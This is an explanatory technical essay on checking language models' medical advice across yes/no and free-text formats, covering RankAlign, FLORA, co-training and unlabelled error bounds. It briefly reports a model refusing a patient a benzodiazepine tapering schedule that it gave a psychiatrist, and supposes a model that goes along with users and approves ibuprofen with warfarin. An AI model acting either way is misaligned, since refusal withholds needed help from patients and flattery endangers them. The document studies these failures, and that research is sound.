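Li and colleagues' test covers only the replies a model happens to write. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the generator and the validator should agree about every candidate answer, including unlikely ones. Unlikely answers matter for safety because a model with millions of users will eventually give some of them.

The yes/no answers and next-word predictions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, disagreed in both directions. The model preferred "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was the most likely next word, but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

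To measure this, the researchers gave each candidate answer two scores and calculated the correlation between them. The validator's score is log( P("yes") / P("no") ). The generator's score is log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. If the model is consistent, the two scores should rise and fall together. Because the generator's score uses a single token, the method suits answers of a word or two but not paragraphs of advice.

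RankAlign is a training method that increases this correlation. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gives w's answer the higher probability. It then trains the validator to be more inclined to say "yes" to w than to l, using this loss:

Loss = −log σ( β · [ log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l) ] )

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The loss is small when the validator ranks the pairs in the same order as the generator.

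RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, but accuracy sometimes fell sharply as agreement improved. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B rose from 19.4 to 56.8. The share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%, and the share that the generator ranked among its 100 most likely continuations fell from 88.6% to 44.5%. Developers who measured only the correlation would have missed both drops and judged RankAlign a clear success. The generator's accuracy on this task changed little for the two Llama models, so the damage is not inevitable.

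RankAlign's direction of training is also a problem for carrying safety labels. It trains the judge to follow the writer, but carried labels start from checked answers, so the writer should follow the judge. The researchers also tried training in that direction, but it worked less well, raising the TriviaQA correlation only to 29.9 and lowering the correlation on a synonym task from 58.4 to 47.1.

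### Correcting for rare wording

A reply can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will use the common term far more often. Similarly, helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but few people asked for an example would name oganesson. Forcing the raw probabilities of such answers to match the validator's verdicts would distort the model's language.

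Their method, FLORA, corrects for this by comparing how likely a reply is under two opposite requests. Let p_C(y) be the probability of reply y when the prompt asks for a correct answer, p_I(y) its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one, and p_V(y) the probability that the validator calls it correct. The derivation imagines a rational speaker who is unsure which answers are correct, but who never gives an answer it thinks is wrong when asked for a correct one, or the reverse. For such a speaker:

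p_C(y) = p_V(y) · a(y)

p_I(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) · b(y)

Here a(y) is the average chance that the speaker picks y from the answers it considers correct, and b(y) is the average chance that it picks y from those it considers incorrect. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the main theorem:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = ( p_C(y) / p_I(y) ) · r(y), where r(y) = b(y) / a(y)

If a phrase is equally common or rare in both situations, r is 1 and the effect of its rarity cancels out. The corrected score is then the log of the remaining ratio:

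s(y) = log p_C(y) − log p_I(y)

As an example, take two replies with these probabilities:

| Reply | When asked for a correct answer | When asked for an incorrect answer | Ratio | Implied chance of being correct, if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 30 | 97% |

The raw probabilities rank A higher, since the model is 100 times as likely to write A as B when asked for a correct answer. The corrected score ranks B higher because a request for an incorrect answer makes B much less likely. However, if r were 0.05 for B and 1 for A, B's odds would fall to 1.5 and A would again rank higher. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that r is impractical to estimate even in simple cases, and assume it is close to 1.

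That assumption could fail on safety questions. When a prompt asks for dangerous medical advice, a safety-trained model may refuse, which makes every piece of dangerous advice improbable. A recommendation to take naproxen with warfarin could then have the same probabilities as reply B, and its ratio of 30 would reflect the refusal instead of the quality of the advice. FLORA also has a version that needs less compute and avoids this request by replacing p_I with the probability of the text without any prompt, which still corrects for rare wording.

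FLORA takes two replies to the same prompt and trains the generator to give the higher corrected score to the one the validator ranks higher. Where correct labels exist, it drops pairs in which following the validator would lower the score of a correct reply or raise that of an incorrect one. It also trains the generator and the validator directly on the labels.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method on following detailed instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of a category. The table shows how often a correct reply scored higher than an incorrect one, where chance is 50%.

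| Task and model | Before training | RankAlign | FLORA, text without a prompt | FLORA, incorrect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 60.8% |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9% | 86.9% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% |

In each row, the better version of FLORA beat both alternatives, though it beat RankAlign by less than a point on categories. The correlation between generator and validator also rose on the first two tasks, from 35.5 to 62.8 on instructions and from 22.4 to 76.3 on Python. Some of the benefit needs no training. On the instruction task, applying the correction that takes less compute to the untrained Gemma 2 9B's scores raised its accuracy at ranking replies from 57.5% to 81.0%.

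The evidence is weaker for the version of FLORA that follows the theorem. On instructions, it left the model worse than before training. That test had only 20 prompts, and the researchers scored every method on it with the correction that takes less compute, which may have put this version at a disadvantage. With another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the better version of FLORA reached 88.9% on Python, below the 94.1% reached by ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels.

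None of these tasks involved safety, and the researchers ranked fixed sets of replies without showing that the model's own top answer improved. Their labels also covered the whole reply. A Python function counts as correct only if it passes every test, and an email only if it follows every instruction. The answer to a yes/no question about ibuprofen covers far less of a reply to a patient.

### The parts of a reply that no question covers

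Suppose a model correctly answers "no" to the ibuprofen question, then in its free-text reply tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and take 1,000 mg of paracetamol every six hours until the pain goes. Under a perfect matching rule, these answers would agree. But the paracetamol adds up to 4,000 mg a day, and the NHS warns that regularly taking more than 2,000 mg a day may slow clotting further.

*Acetaminophen and warfarin* (acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol) describes a patient who took exactly that dose. She was on warfarin and could not take anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Her doctors aimed to keep her INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, between 2.5 and 4.0. It was 2.4 the day before minor surgery. Three days after the operation, she returned with bleeding from the wound and an INR of 5.1.

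One case cannot show how often this interaction happens, but there is broader evidence for it. *The association between warfarin usage and international normalized ratio increase* analysed reports of side effects sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the drugs that patients took alongside warfarin, paracetamol had the strongest association with a raised INR. Paracetamol and a raised INR appeared together 1.81 times as often as expected by chance. Such reports can't establish cause, partly because people who take paracetamol may be ill in other ways that affect clotting.

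A reply is safe only if it is safe on every point that matters:

Safe reply = safe on point 1 AND safe on point 2 AND … AND safe on point k

A checked answer about ibuprofen settles one of these points. Suppose four others matter, such as the choice of substitute and its dose, and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently. Even if the carried label about ibuprofen is always correct, only about 81% of the replies that pass will be safe overall.

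Real cases can involve many more points. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of requests to specialists, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 core cases, or about 42 per case.

A reply can match a checkable answer and still fail the patient through what it leaves out, as an example from Gringras shows. A patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous, so each reply would agree with the correct answer to a yes/no question about that danger. All five also refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, although they suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the prompt came from a psychiatrist asking about a similar patient, the same model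 provided a schedule every time. The average score for harm from omission, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.0 for the patient's version and 0.2 for the psychiatrist's. Opus itself assigned these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the difference in content.

A model's judgement of its own reply can have the same blind spot. One of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests checks whether a model will endorse a correct answer supported by incomplete reasoning. Removing this test substantially weakened the link between consistency and medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare such answers to a common failure in models' advice on how urgently a patient needs care, where the general advice is right but the reply leaves out warnings, follow-up steps or the signs that should send the patient to hospital.

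Developers can cover more of what a reply contains by asking more checkable questions. A program could extract every drug and dose from the reply and look each one up in a database, which would catch both the naproxen and the excessive paracetamol if the database includes dose limits. Omissions are harder to catch because the reply contains nothing to extract. Someone has to list in advance what a good reply should include, as Gringras did with six to eight critical actions for each scenario. Experts can reuse the list for any model's replies to that scenario, but not for a patient whose situation nobody anticipated.

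Each carried label should therefore describe only what the original question tested, such as "does not recommend ibuprofen", instead of calling the whole reply "safe". This distinction is easy to lose in training, because fine-tuning a model on a reply that passed the ibuprofen check makes the entire reply more likely, including a dose of paracetamol that nobody checked.

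## What agreement proves about error in the open-ended format

Suppose a model gets 5% of yes/no questions about drug pairs wrong, and its free-text advice contradicts its yes/no answers on 14% of the same questions. Then between 9% and 19% of its free-text replies are wrong on the point the question covers. Developers can get this range by counting, but to get a single figure they have to assume how often the model makes the same mistake in both formats. The figure is 10% if mistakes in the two formats are independent, and close to 19% if the model repeats nearly all of its yes/no mistakes in free text.

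The formulas are for patients' messages that nobody has checked. The model can still answer a yes/no version of each message, and a separate sample with an answer key shows how often such answers are wrong. When a question has an answer key, developers can compare the free-text reply with the key directly instead.

### Learning from another view's labels

The theory behind this comes from co-training. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to recognise the home pages of university courses. Unlabelled pages were plentiful, but labelled pages were scarce because a person had to read each one. Each page had two views: the words on the page, and the words in links to it from other pages.

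Their theory makes two assumptions about these views:

- **Each view is sufficient.** With enough labelled examples, a program could classify every page correctly from either view alone.
- **The views are conditionally independent.** Once you know whether a page is a course page, the words on it tell you nothing further about the words in the links.

In their experiment, the algorithm worked as follows:

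1. Train one classifier on page words and another on link words, using 12 labelled pages (three course pages and nine others).
2. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. Each classifier picks the page it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
3. Add these pages and their pseudo-labels to the training set, and refill the pool at random.
4. Retrain both classifiers and repeat, for 30 rounds in all.

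When Blum and Mitchell combined the two classifiers, the error rate on held-out pages was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% after training on the 12 labelled pages alone. Most of the improvement came from the page classifier, whose error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. Labelling every page "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. These results show that the method can work, but they are averages over five random splits of a single dataset of 1,051 pages, so they don't show how often it works.

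### Why one view's mistakes can act as random noise

Blum and Mitchell proved that a classifier can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the mistakes are random with respect to the classifier's inputs.

Take a crude rule that labels a page as a course page if it contains the word "handouts". Let p be the share of all pages that are course pages, r the share that the rule flags, and q the share of flagged pages that really are course pages. The rule's two error rates are then:

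Share of course pages it misses: α = 1 − qr/p

Share of other pages it wrongly flags: β = (1 − q)r / (1 − p)

Adding them gives:

α + β = 1 − r(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

This sum is below 1 whenever q is greater than p, which only requires that flagged pages are more likely than average to be course pages. Blum and Mitchell show that if a type of rule can be learned from examples with ordinary random labelling errors, it can also be learned from examples with these two error rates, as long as their sum is below 1.

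In their data, 22% of pages were course pages. Suppose "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and 66% of those are course pages. A rule that labels every page containing "handouts" a course page then flags 30% of course pages and about 4% of the others. These labels are poor, since they miss 70% of the course pages. But under conditional independence, the misses are unrelated to the words in the links. A link phrase that points only to course pages will therefore get the label "course page" 30% of the time, and one that points only to other pages will get it about 4% of the time. With enough unlabelled pages, the link classifier can tell the two phrases apart.

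This argument fails when errors are shared. Suppose a model wrongly treats naproxen as safe with warfarin. Its pseudo-labels for questions about naproxen will all be wrong in the same direction, and the free-text view shows which questions mention naproxen. A learner would treat the mistake as a pattern and reproduce it, and more unlabelled data would only make the pattern clearer.

A learner also can't tell from agreement alone which answers are right. Under Blum and Mitchell's assumptions, four pairs of rules agree on every example: the correct pair, its opposite, the pair that always answers yes, and the pair that always answers no. The learner uses the initial weak rule to identify the correct pair.

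Blum and Mitchell thought conditional independence was somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it. But they added that their theorem could be read as showing "why this is not really so plausible after all", since the assumption makes learning from unlabelled data so easy. The assumption is even less plausible for two prompts to one model, because the same model produces both answers.

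Training can still succeed when the assumption fails. Later analyses replaced it with weaker conditions such as expansion, which roughly requires that one view is often confident where the other is not. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) co-trained the outputs of a large prompted model with a much smaller language model. They describe the two views as highly dependent, yet the trained models often became more accurate than the pseudo-labels they learned from. Guarantees are harder to get. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) proves that expected error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor, but the proof still relies on the standard co-training assumptions.

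### A limit on error from unlabelled agreement

Blum and Mitchell's theorem says that learning is possible, but it does not say how accurate a particular classifier is. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2002), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, supplied a limit on the error that anyone can calculate from unlabelled examples. Let h₁ and h₂ be the answers from the two views, and i one of the possible labels. If the views are conditionally independent, then with high probability:

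P(h₁ ≠ i when the true label is i) ≤ [ P(h₁ ≠ i when h₂ = i) + ε ] / γ

γ = P(h₁ = i when h₂ = i) − P(h₁ ≠ i when h₂ = i) − 2ε

The probabilities on the right are observed rates of agreement and disagreement, and ε allows for sampling error. The result requires γ to be positive for every label, so the two views must agree more often than not.

In the warfarin example, suppose the correct answer to half the questions is "no" and the model makes mistakes equally often on both halves. The formats disagree 14% of the time whichever answer the model gives. With a very large sample, the limit for each format is 0.14 / (0.86 − 0.14), or about 19%. With ε at 0.02, it rises to about 24%. If the formats disagreed on a third of the questions, the limit would be 100%, which is useless.

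The 19% limit requires no labels, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that unlabelled data can't show which label is which. If a model swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in both formats, its agreement rate would not change. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore prove their result only up to a relabelling of the answers. A small number of checked labels can determine which labelling is correct.

The second is that the allowance ε grows with the length of the shortest description of the two classifiers, because a complicated classifier can be fitted to agree on the sample by chance. If developers trained a language model with billions of parameters to agree on the same prompts they use to measure agreement, the allowance would be too large for the estimate to be useful. They can avoid this by measuring agreement on fresh prompts after training, because the ordinary margin of error for a random sample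 is then enough.

Dasgupta and colleagues also allow either classifier to give no answer, and they count errors only when it answers. This suits free text, where some replies to a patient never mention ibuprofen. Developers can leave those replies out of the calculation, but the resulting limit doesn't apply to them.

### Turning disagreement into an error rate

Checked answers allow a more direct calculation. Let e₁ be the share of wrong answers in the checkable format, e₂ the share of wrong free-text replies, d the share of items on which the two disagree, and e₁₂ the share on which both are wrong. "Wrong" refers only to the point the question covers, such as whether to take ibuprofen.

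If there are only two possible answers, the formats disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Adding e₁ and e₂ counts each shared error twice, although on those items the formats agree. Removing both counts gives:

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, state the same identity in terms of agreement, which is 1 − d. Rearranging it gives the free-text error rate:

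e₂ = d − e₁ + 2e₁₂

Developers can measure d by running the matching rule on unlabelled items, and e₁ by using the answer key. They cannot observe e₁₂ on unlabelled items, because two answers that agree may both be wrong.

If errors in the two formats are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes:

e₂ = (d − e₁) / (1 − 2e₁)

With e₁ = 0.05 and d = 0.14, this is 0.09 / 0.90, or 10%.

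If the errors are not independent, let c be their covariance, which is the amount by which e₁₂ exceeds e₁ × e₂. Then:

e₂ = (d − e₁ + 2c) / (1 − 2e₁)

A covariance of 0.03 raises the estimate to 0.15 / 0.90, or about 17%. At that covariance, the free-text reply is wrong in 77% of the cases where the yes/no answer is wrong. The table shows how the estimate depends on this share when e₁ is 5% and d is 14%.

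| Wrong yes/no answers whose free-text reply is also wrong | Free-text error rate | Error rate among agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 14% | 2.9% |
| 77% (c = 0.03) | 17% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 19% | 5.8% |

When developers use agreement as a filter, the last column, e₁₂ / (1 − d), gives the share of errors in the pairs they keep. Since e₁₂ can't exceed e₁, this share is at most e₁ / (1 − d), or 5.8% in the example. The filter helps in every row, but it removes about 95% of the wrong replies when errors are independent and only about 74% when they are fully shared.

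By the identity, the agreement rate equals the accuracy of the free text only when e₁ = 2e₁₂, meaning that exactly half of the wrong yes/no answers have a wrong free-text reply. In the example, 86% agreement would mean 86% accuracy only under that condition. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four items, in which two classifiers are each wrong on two items and share one of those errors. The agreement rate and the accuracy are both 50%, so they match even though both classifiers perform at chance. Agreement would usually understate the accuracy of the free text if the errors were independent, and would overstate it if they were heavily shared.

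The formula for independent errors also requires a slightly stronger assumption than Blum and Mitchell's. If one true answer is harder to get right in both formats, errors will coincide more often than the formula assumes, even when the views are conditionally independent. Suppose that on the 10% of items where the drugs are dangerous together, the model is wrong 32% of the time in yes/no format and 64% of the time in free text. On the other 90%, it is wrong 2% and 4% of the time. The overall error rates are again 5% and 10%, but the formats now disagree on only 10.8% of items, so the formula would estimate the free-text error rate at 6.4% instead of 10%. Developers can reduce this problem by estimating errors separately for each true answer.

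### A range that needs no independence

Developers with checked answers can avoid assumptions about shared errors altogether if they accept a range. Every wrong free-text reply falls into one of two groups. Either it disagrees with the yes/no answer, and at most a share d of items can be in this group, or it agrees with the yes/no answer, which must then be wrong too. At most a share e₁ of items can be in the second group. Therefore:

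e₂ ≤ e₁ + d

The lower limit comes from the same kind of counting. Whenever the two formats disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so d can't exceed e₁ + e₂. Whenever the yes/no answer is wrong, the free-text reply either disagrees with it or is wrong as well, so e₁ can't exceed d + e₂. Together these give:

e₂ ≥ |d − e₁|

In the example, the limits are 14% + 5% = 19% and 14% − 5% = 9%. Unlike the exact formulas, these limits also hold with more than two possible answers, such as "avoid", "fine" and "ask your doctor".

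Developers need checked labels to find e₁, and without e₁ they cannot calculate either limit on the free-text error rate. With checked labels, they can calculate both limits without assuming that errors are independent. They need that assumption, or another one about shared errors, only if they want a more precise estimate than the range or have no checked labels.

Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, used the upper limit to extend an error guarantee from one classifier to another they wanted to use. They measured how often the two disagreed on unlabelled data and added that rate to the guarantee. They treated disagreement as a distance, which makes the upper limit a version of the triangle inequality.

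Their version also allows for chance in both samples. Suppose developers find 50 errors in 1,000 checked answers and 140 disagreements in 1,000 unlabelled pairs. At 95% confidence for the combined result, the upper limit rises from 19% to about 23%. Increasing the unlabelled sample to 10,000 pairs with the same disagreement rate lowers the limit to about 21%. Most of the remaining allowance for chance then comes from the checked sample.

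For language models, the limit also needs a term for mistakes by the matching rule. Let m be the share of all pairs that the rule calls agreeing although they really conflict. The upper limit becomes:

e₂ ≤ e₁ + d + m

Here d is the disagreement rate measured with the rule. People can estimate m by reading a random sample of the pairs that the rule marked as matching. If 2% of those pairs conflict, m is 0.02 × 0.86, or about 0.017, and the upper limit rises to nearly 21%. If the rule instead marks some matching pairs as conflicts, the upper limit is still valid but looser than necessary. The lower limit becomes too high, so developers should subtract the share of such mistakes from d before calculating the lower limit.

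The error and disagreement rates must come from the same kind of items. Kääriäinen and Langford's only assumption about the data is that labelled and unlabelled examples come independently from the same distribution. Developers could easily break it by measuring e₁ on tidy questions about drug pairs and d on patients' messages. If the model got 15% of yes/no questions describing real patients wrong, the correct upper limit would be 29%, and the 19% calculated from tidy questions would be too low.

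The two formats must also have the same correct answer, so the yes/no question has to include every detail of the patient's message that could change the answer, such as a doctor's approval of ibuprofen.

We can learn little about rare harms from an upper limit on the average error rate. If only three replies in 1,000 would seriously injure someone, knowing that fewer than 190 are wrong does not help much.

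### Estimating errors without labels from three views

Two views without checked labels are not enough to calculate both error rates, because the disagreement rate gives only one equation for two unknowns. The same 14% disagreement fits independent error rates of 5% and 10%, of 0% and 14%, or of about 7.6% in each format. A checked sample solves the problem by supplying e₁, and a third view can solve it without any labels if all the errors are independent.

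Let a₁₂ be the rate at which views 1 and 2 agree, and define a₁₃ and a₂₃ in the same way. With independent errors, the identity for two views factorises:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Each pair of views gives an equation of this form, so there are three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

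Suppose the third view is another company's model answering the same patients. The yes/no answers agree with the free-text replies 86% of the time and with the third view 77% of the time, and the free-text replies agree with the third view 74% of the time. The right-hand side is then 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. Its square root is 0.9, so e₁, the error rate of the yes/no answers, is 5%. The same steps give error rates of 10% for the free-text replies and 20% for the third view.

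The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the error rates 95%, 90% and 80%. Those rates produce the same agreement, because views that are nearly always wrong agree as often as views that are nearly always right. Platanios and colleagues rule them out by assuming that every view does better than chance.

The idea began in work on medical records, before machine learning researchers took it up. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often different observers made mistakes in recording a patient's details when nobody knew the true answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It allows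 more than two possible answers to a question, and each observer can have a different error rate for each true answer.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extended the algebraic approach to many classifiers at once, using the same kind of product structure in how their answers vary together. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) solves directly for the accuracy of label sources in groups of three, then trains a model on their labels.

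Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, generalised the result beyond right and wrong answers. Their method can also estimate losses that depend on a model's confidence, such as the log loss commonly used in training. It needs three views that are conditionally independent given the true label, but the test data can differ greatly from the training data. It needs more unlabelled examples when the rarest label is rarer or when the labels are harder to distinguish from the views.

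They tested it on images of handwritten digits. To guarantee independence, they built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They then dimmed parts of the test images by varying amounts, and the method estimated the error accurately without labels. The test shows that the mathematics works when the independence assumption is true, but they had to construct the data to make it so.

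Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their work, but they offer a relaxed version in which the views need to be independent only within subgroups of a label, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. For drug questions, a subgroup might be all the questions about naproxen. The relaxed version would help if the model were merely less accurate on naproxen, but not if every view were usually wrong about it, because the views would then no longer beat chance within that subgroup.

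Assuming independence gave poor estimates on real data. Platanios and colleagues used classifiers that sort noun phrases into 15 categories, such as rivers and drugs, and had about 20,000 labelled examples per category to check the estimates. When they applied the three-view formula to three of the classifiers, the estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, a large error given that many of the true error rates were below 10%. Some estimates fell outside the possible range. The classifiers' designers had tried to make the errors independent, but joint errors were still far more common than independence predicts.

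An alternative method did better. From all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, it selects those with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, its estimates were off by 0.5 points on average, and it ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, its estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. Selecting for the least dependence is also optimistic for several prompts to one model, where the main worry is that errors are strongly dependent.

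Logic can also reveal errors. In a second paper titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added constraints between questions, such as categories that exclude each other. If a set of answers breaks a constraint, at least one must be wrong. For example, these three answers can't all be right: ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller, all such painkillers are dangerous with warfarin, and ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. On four real datasets, the paper's estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy. Such constraints can expose an error that the model repeats in every format, if its other answers conflict with that error.

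Checked labels can also show when the three-view method has gone wrong. Suppose the true error rates are 5% for yes/no answers, 17% for free text and 20% for the third view, and errors in the first two have a covariance of 0.03. The three agreement rates would then be 86%, 77% and 70%. From these, the formula would estimate error rates of about 0.7%, 13% and 23%, which are too low for the two formats that share mistakes and too high for the independent view. An answer key would reveal the problem by showing that 5% of the yes/no answers are wrong.

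The key can also correct the estimate. If e₁ is known to be 5%, the agreement between the yes/no answers and the third view gives an error of 20% for the third view. The agreement between the third view and the free text then gives the correct error for the free text, 17%. Errors shared by the model's own two formats don't affect this result, because the calculation never uses the agreement between those formats. But it requires the third view's errors to be independent of the errors in each format. Another company's model may not meet this requirement, because it could have learned the same mistakes from the same medical texts.

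## Why two prompts to one model share errors

When one model answers the same question in two formats, its mistakes tend to coincide more often than independent mistakes would, because both answers come from the same weights and training data. Developers can still carry labels from one format to the other under expansion, a weaker condition than independence, but the guarantee also requires a model that is never confidently wrong. Using another company's model removes less of the overlap than developers might hope. A second source that doesn't depend on a model's memory, such as a drug database or a pharmacist, is more promising, although the case for the database rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

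### Where shared errors come from

Missing knowledge is one source of shared errors, such as the gap Rayeed found in medical texts. If a model's training texts often recommend naproxen for back pain but rarely mention warfarin alongside it, the model may say the two drugs are safe together and also recommend naproxen to a patient on warfarin.

Two prompts can also share errors because some questions are harder than others. If the right advice depends on a patient's kidney function, a model may get it wrong whichever way the patient asks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between repeated answers from one model to these differences in difficulty.

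Many questions also have one unusually tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Those were different models, and two prompts to a single model have even more in common. Habits from later training can also cause shared errors. For example, a model that has learned to go along with users may approve ibuprofen in both formats if the patient says they have always taken it.

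Some apparent errors come from the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly in both formats will seem to have made the same mistake twice.

Other mistakes occur in only one format. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the answer options of 48 science questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, although with so few questions, chance could explain part of these drops. A mistake caused by an option's position should not recur in free text, so comparing the formats can expose it.

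### How often one model repeats its mistakes

Ding's main study shows how stable a model's mistakes can be. Fifty-three graduate students wrote their own prompts and asked a model each of their assigned questions 50 times. On 28% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of the 50 answers a student received agreed and at most 30% were correct. An average of only 2.5 students tried each question with each model, and they may have shared code, so the wordings probably varied less than might be expected from the number of students.

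Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, whose answers agreed less often, the figure was 36%.

These results come from a single format. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares two, using matched multiple-choice and open-ended questions about audio recordings:

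| | Free text passes | Free text fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice right** | 21% | 19% |
| **Multiple choice wrong** | 6% | 15% |

The other 39% of free-text answers earned partial credit. Among the clear cases, models failed in free text on 71% of the questions they got wrong in multiple choice and on 48% of those they got right. If the errors were independent, both figures would be 56%. The correlation between the errors is about 0.23, so the two formats share some errors but far from all. If errors in the warfarin example had the same correlation, the covariance formula would give a free-text error rate of about 14% instead of 10%.

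The audio figures pool several models, and some of the overlap may arise because weaker models fail more often in both formats. The figures also measure comprehension, not safety. Developers would need to make the same table for their own model and questions.

Varying the prompt sometimes helps. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), 12 prompts that checked different aspects of a proof did better than the best single prompt repeated 12 times, and their votes were less correlated. Merging all 12 into one long prompt gave no such benefit.

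*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) found no gain from mixing solving strategies on competition mathematics. Eight attempts with one prompt solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 problems across 21 runs. Three mixtures of four strategies scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the normal variation between runs. Nitarach argues that random sampling had already made the errors independent. However, the formula used to estimate their correlation gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts regardless of the votes, so only the scores are useful evidence.

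These two results may suggest that prompts help more when they direct a model to different parts of an answer than when they suggest different routes to the same answer. For a patient on warfarin, separate questions about the painkiller, its dose and the patient's other illnesses would then help more than three wordings of the ibuprofen question.

### Expansion, a weaker condition than independence

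*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) proves that co-training can succeed if the items answered confidently in one view keep including some not yet answered confidently in the other.

Take only the items that truly belong to the class a developer wants to recognise, such as messages about drugs that are dangerous with warfarin. Let S₁ be the items that the classifier for view 1 confidently recognises, and S₂ the same for view 2. The items are ε-expanding if, for every possible pair of such sets:

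P(in exactly one of S₁ and S₂) ≥ ε · min[ P(in both), P(in neither) ]

Here ε is positive. The items in exactly one set matter because those are where one view can learn from the other.

Suppose there are 100 messages about dangerous combinations, and a model confidently recognises the danger in 40 in yes/no format and in 40 in free text. If 30 messages are in both groups, 20 are in exactly one and 50 are in neither. The ratio is 20/30, so the groups meet the condition for any ε up to 0.67, and each format can label ten messages that the other missed. If both groups contain the same 40 messages, no message is in exactly one group, so training stops with 60 messages unlabelled.

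Views can depend heavily on each other and still expand. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each cluster of items in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. Yes/no questions about ibuprofen, for instance, might occur with messages about back pain, headaches and sprains. Some messages about back pain also mention naproxen, so a label can spread through them from questions about ibuprofen to questions about naproxen. If the clusters form a well-connected network, labels eventually reach all of them. In another example, the second view copies the first except for one randomly chosen feature. These views also expand, but slowly, and the number of training rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

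The proof's second requirement, that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong", is demanding. Balcan and colleagues informally analysed what happens when a small share of links join items from different classes. Correct labels spread quickly at first, but wrong labels spread too, and they keep spreading after the correct ones have run out of new items. Overall accuracy therefore rises and then falls, as it did in their simulations. Developers need some labelled examples to know when to stop spreading labels.

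Language models often break this requirement, as gpt-4.1 did on GPQA. Developers can restore it for items with an answer key by discarding every yes/no answer that doesn't match the key, but this doesn't remove confident mistakes on other items.

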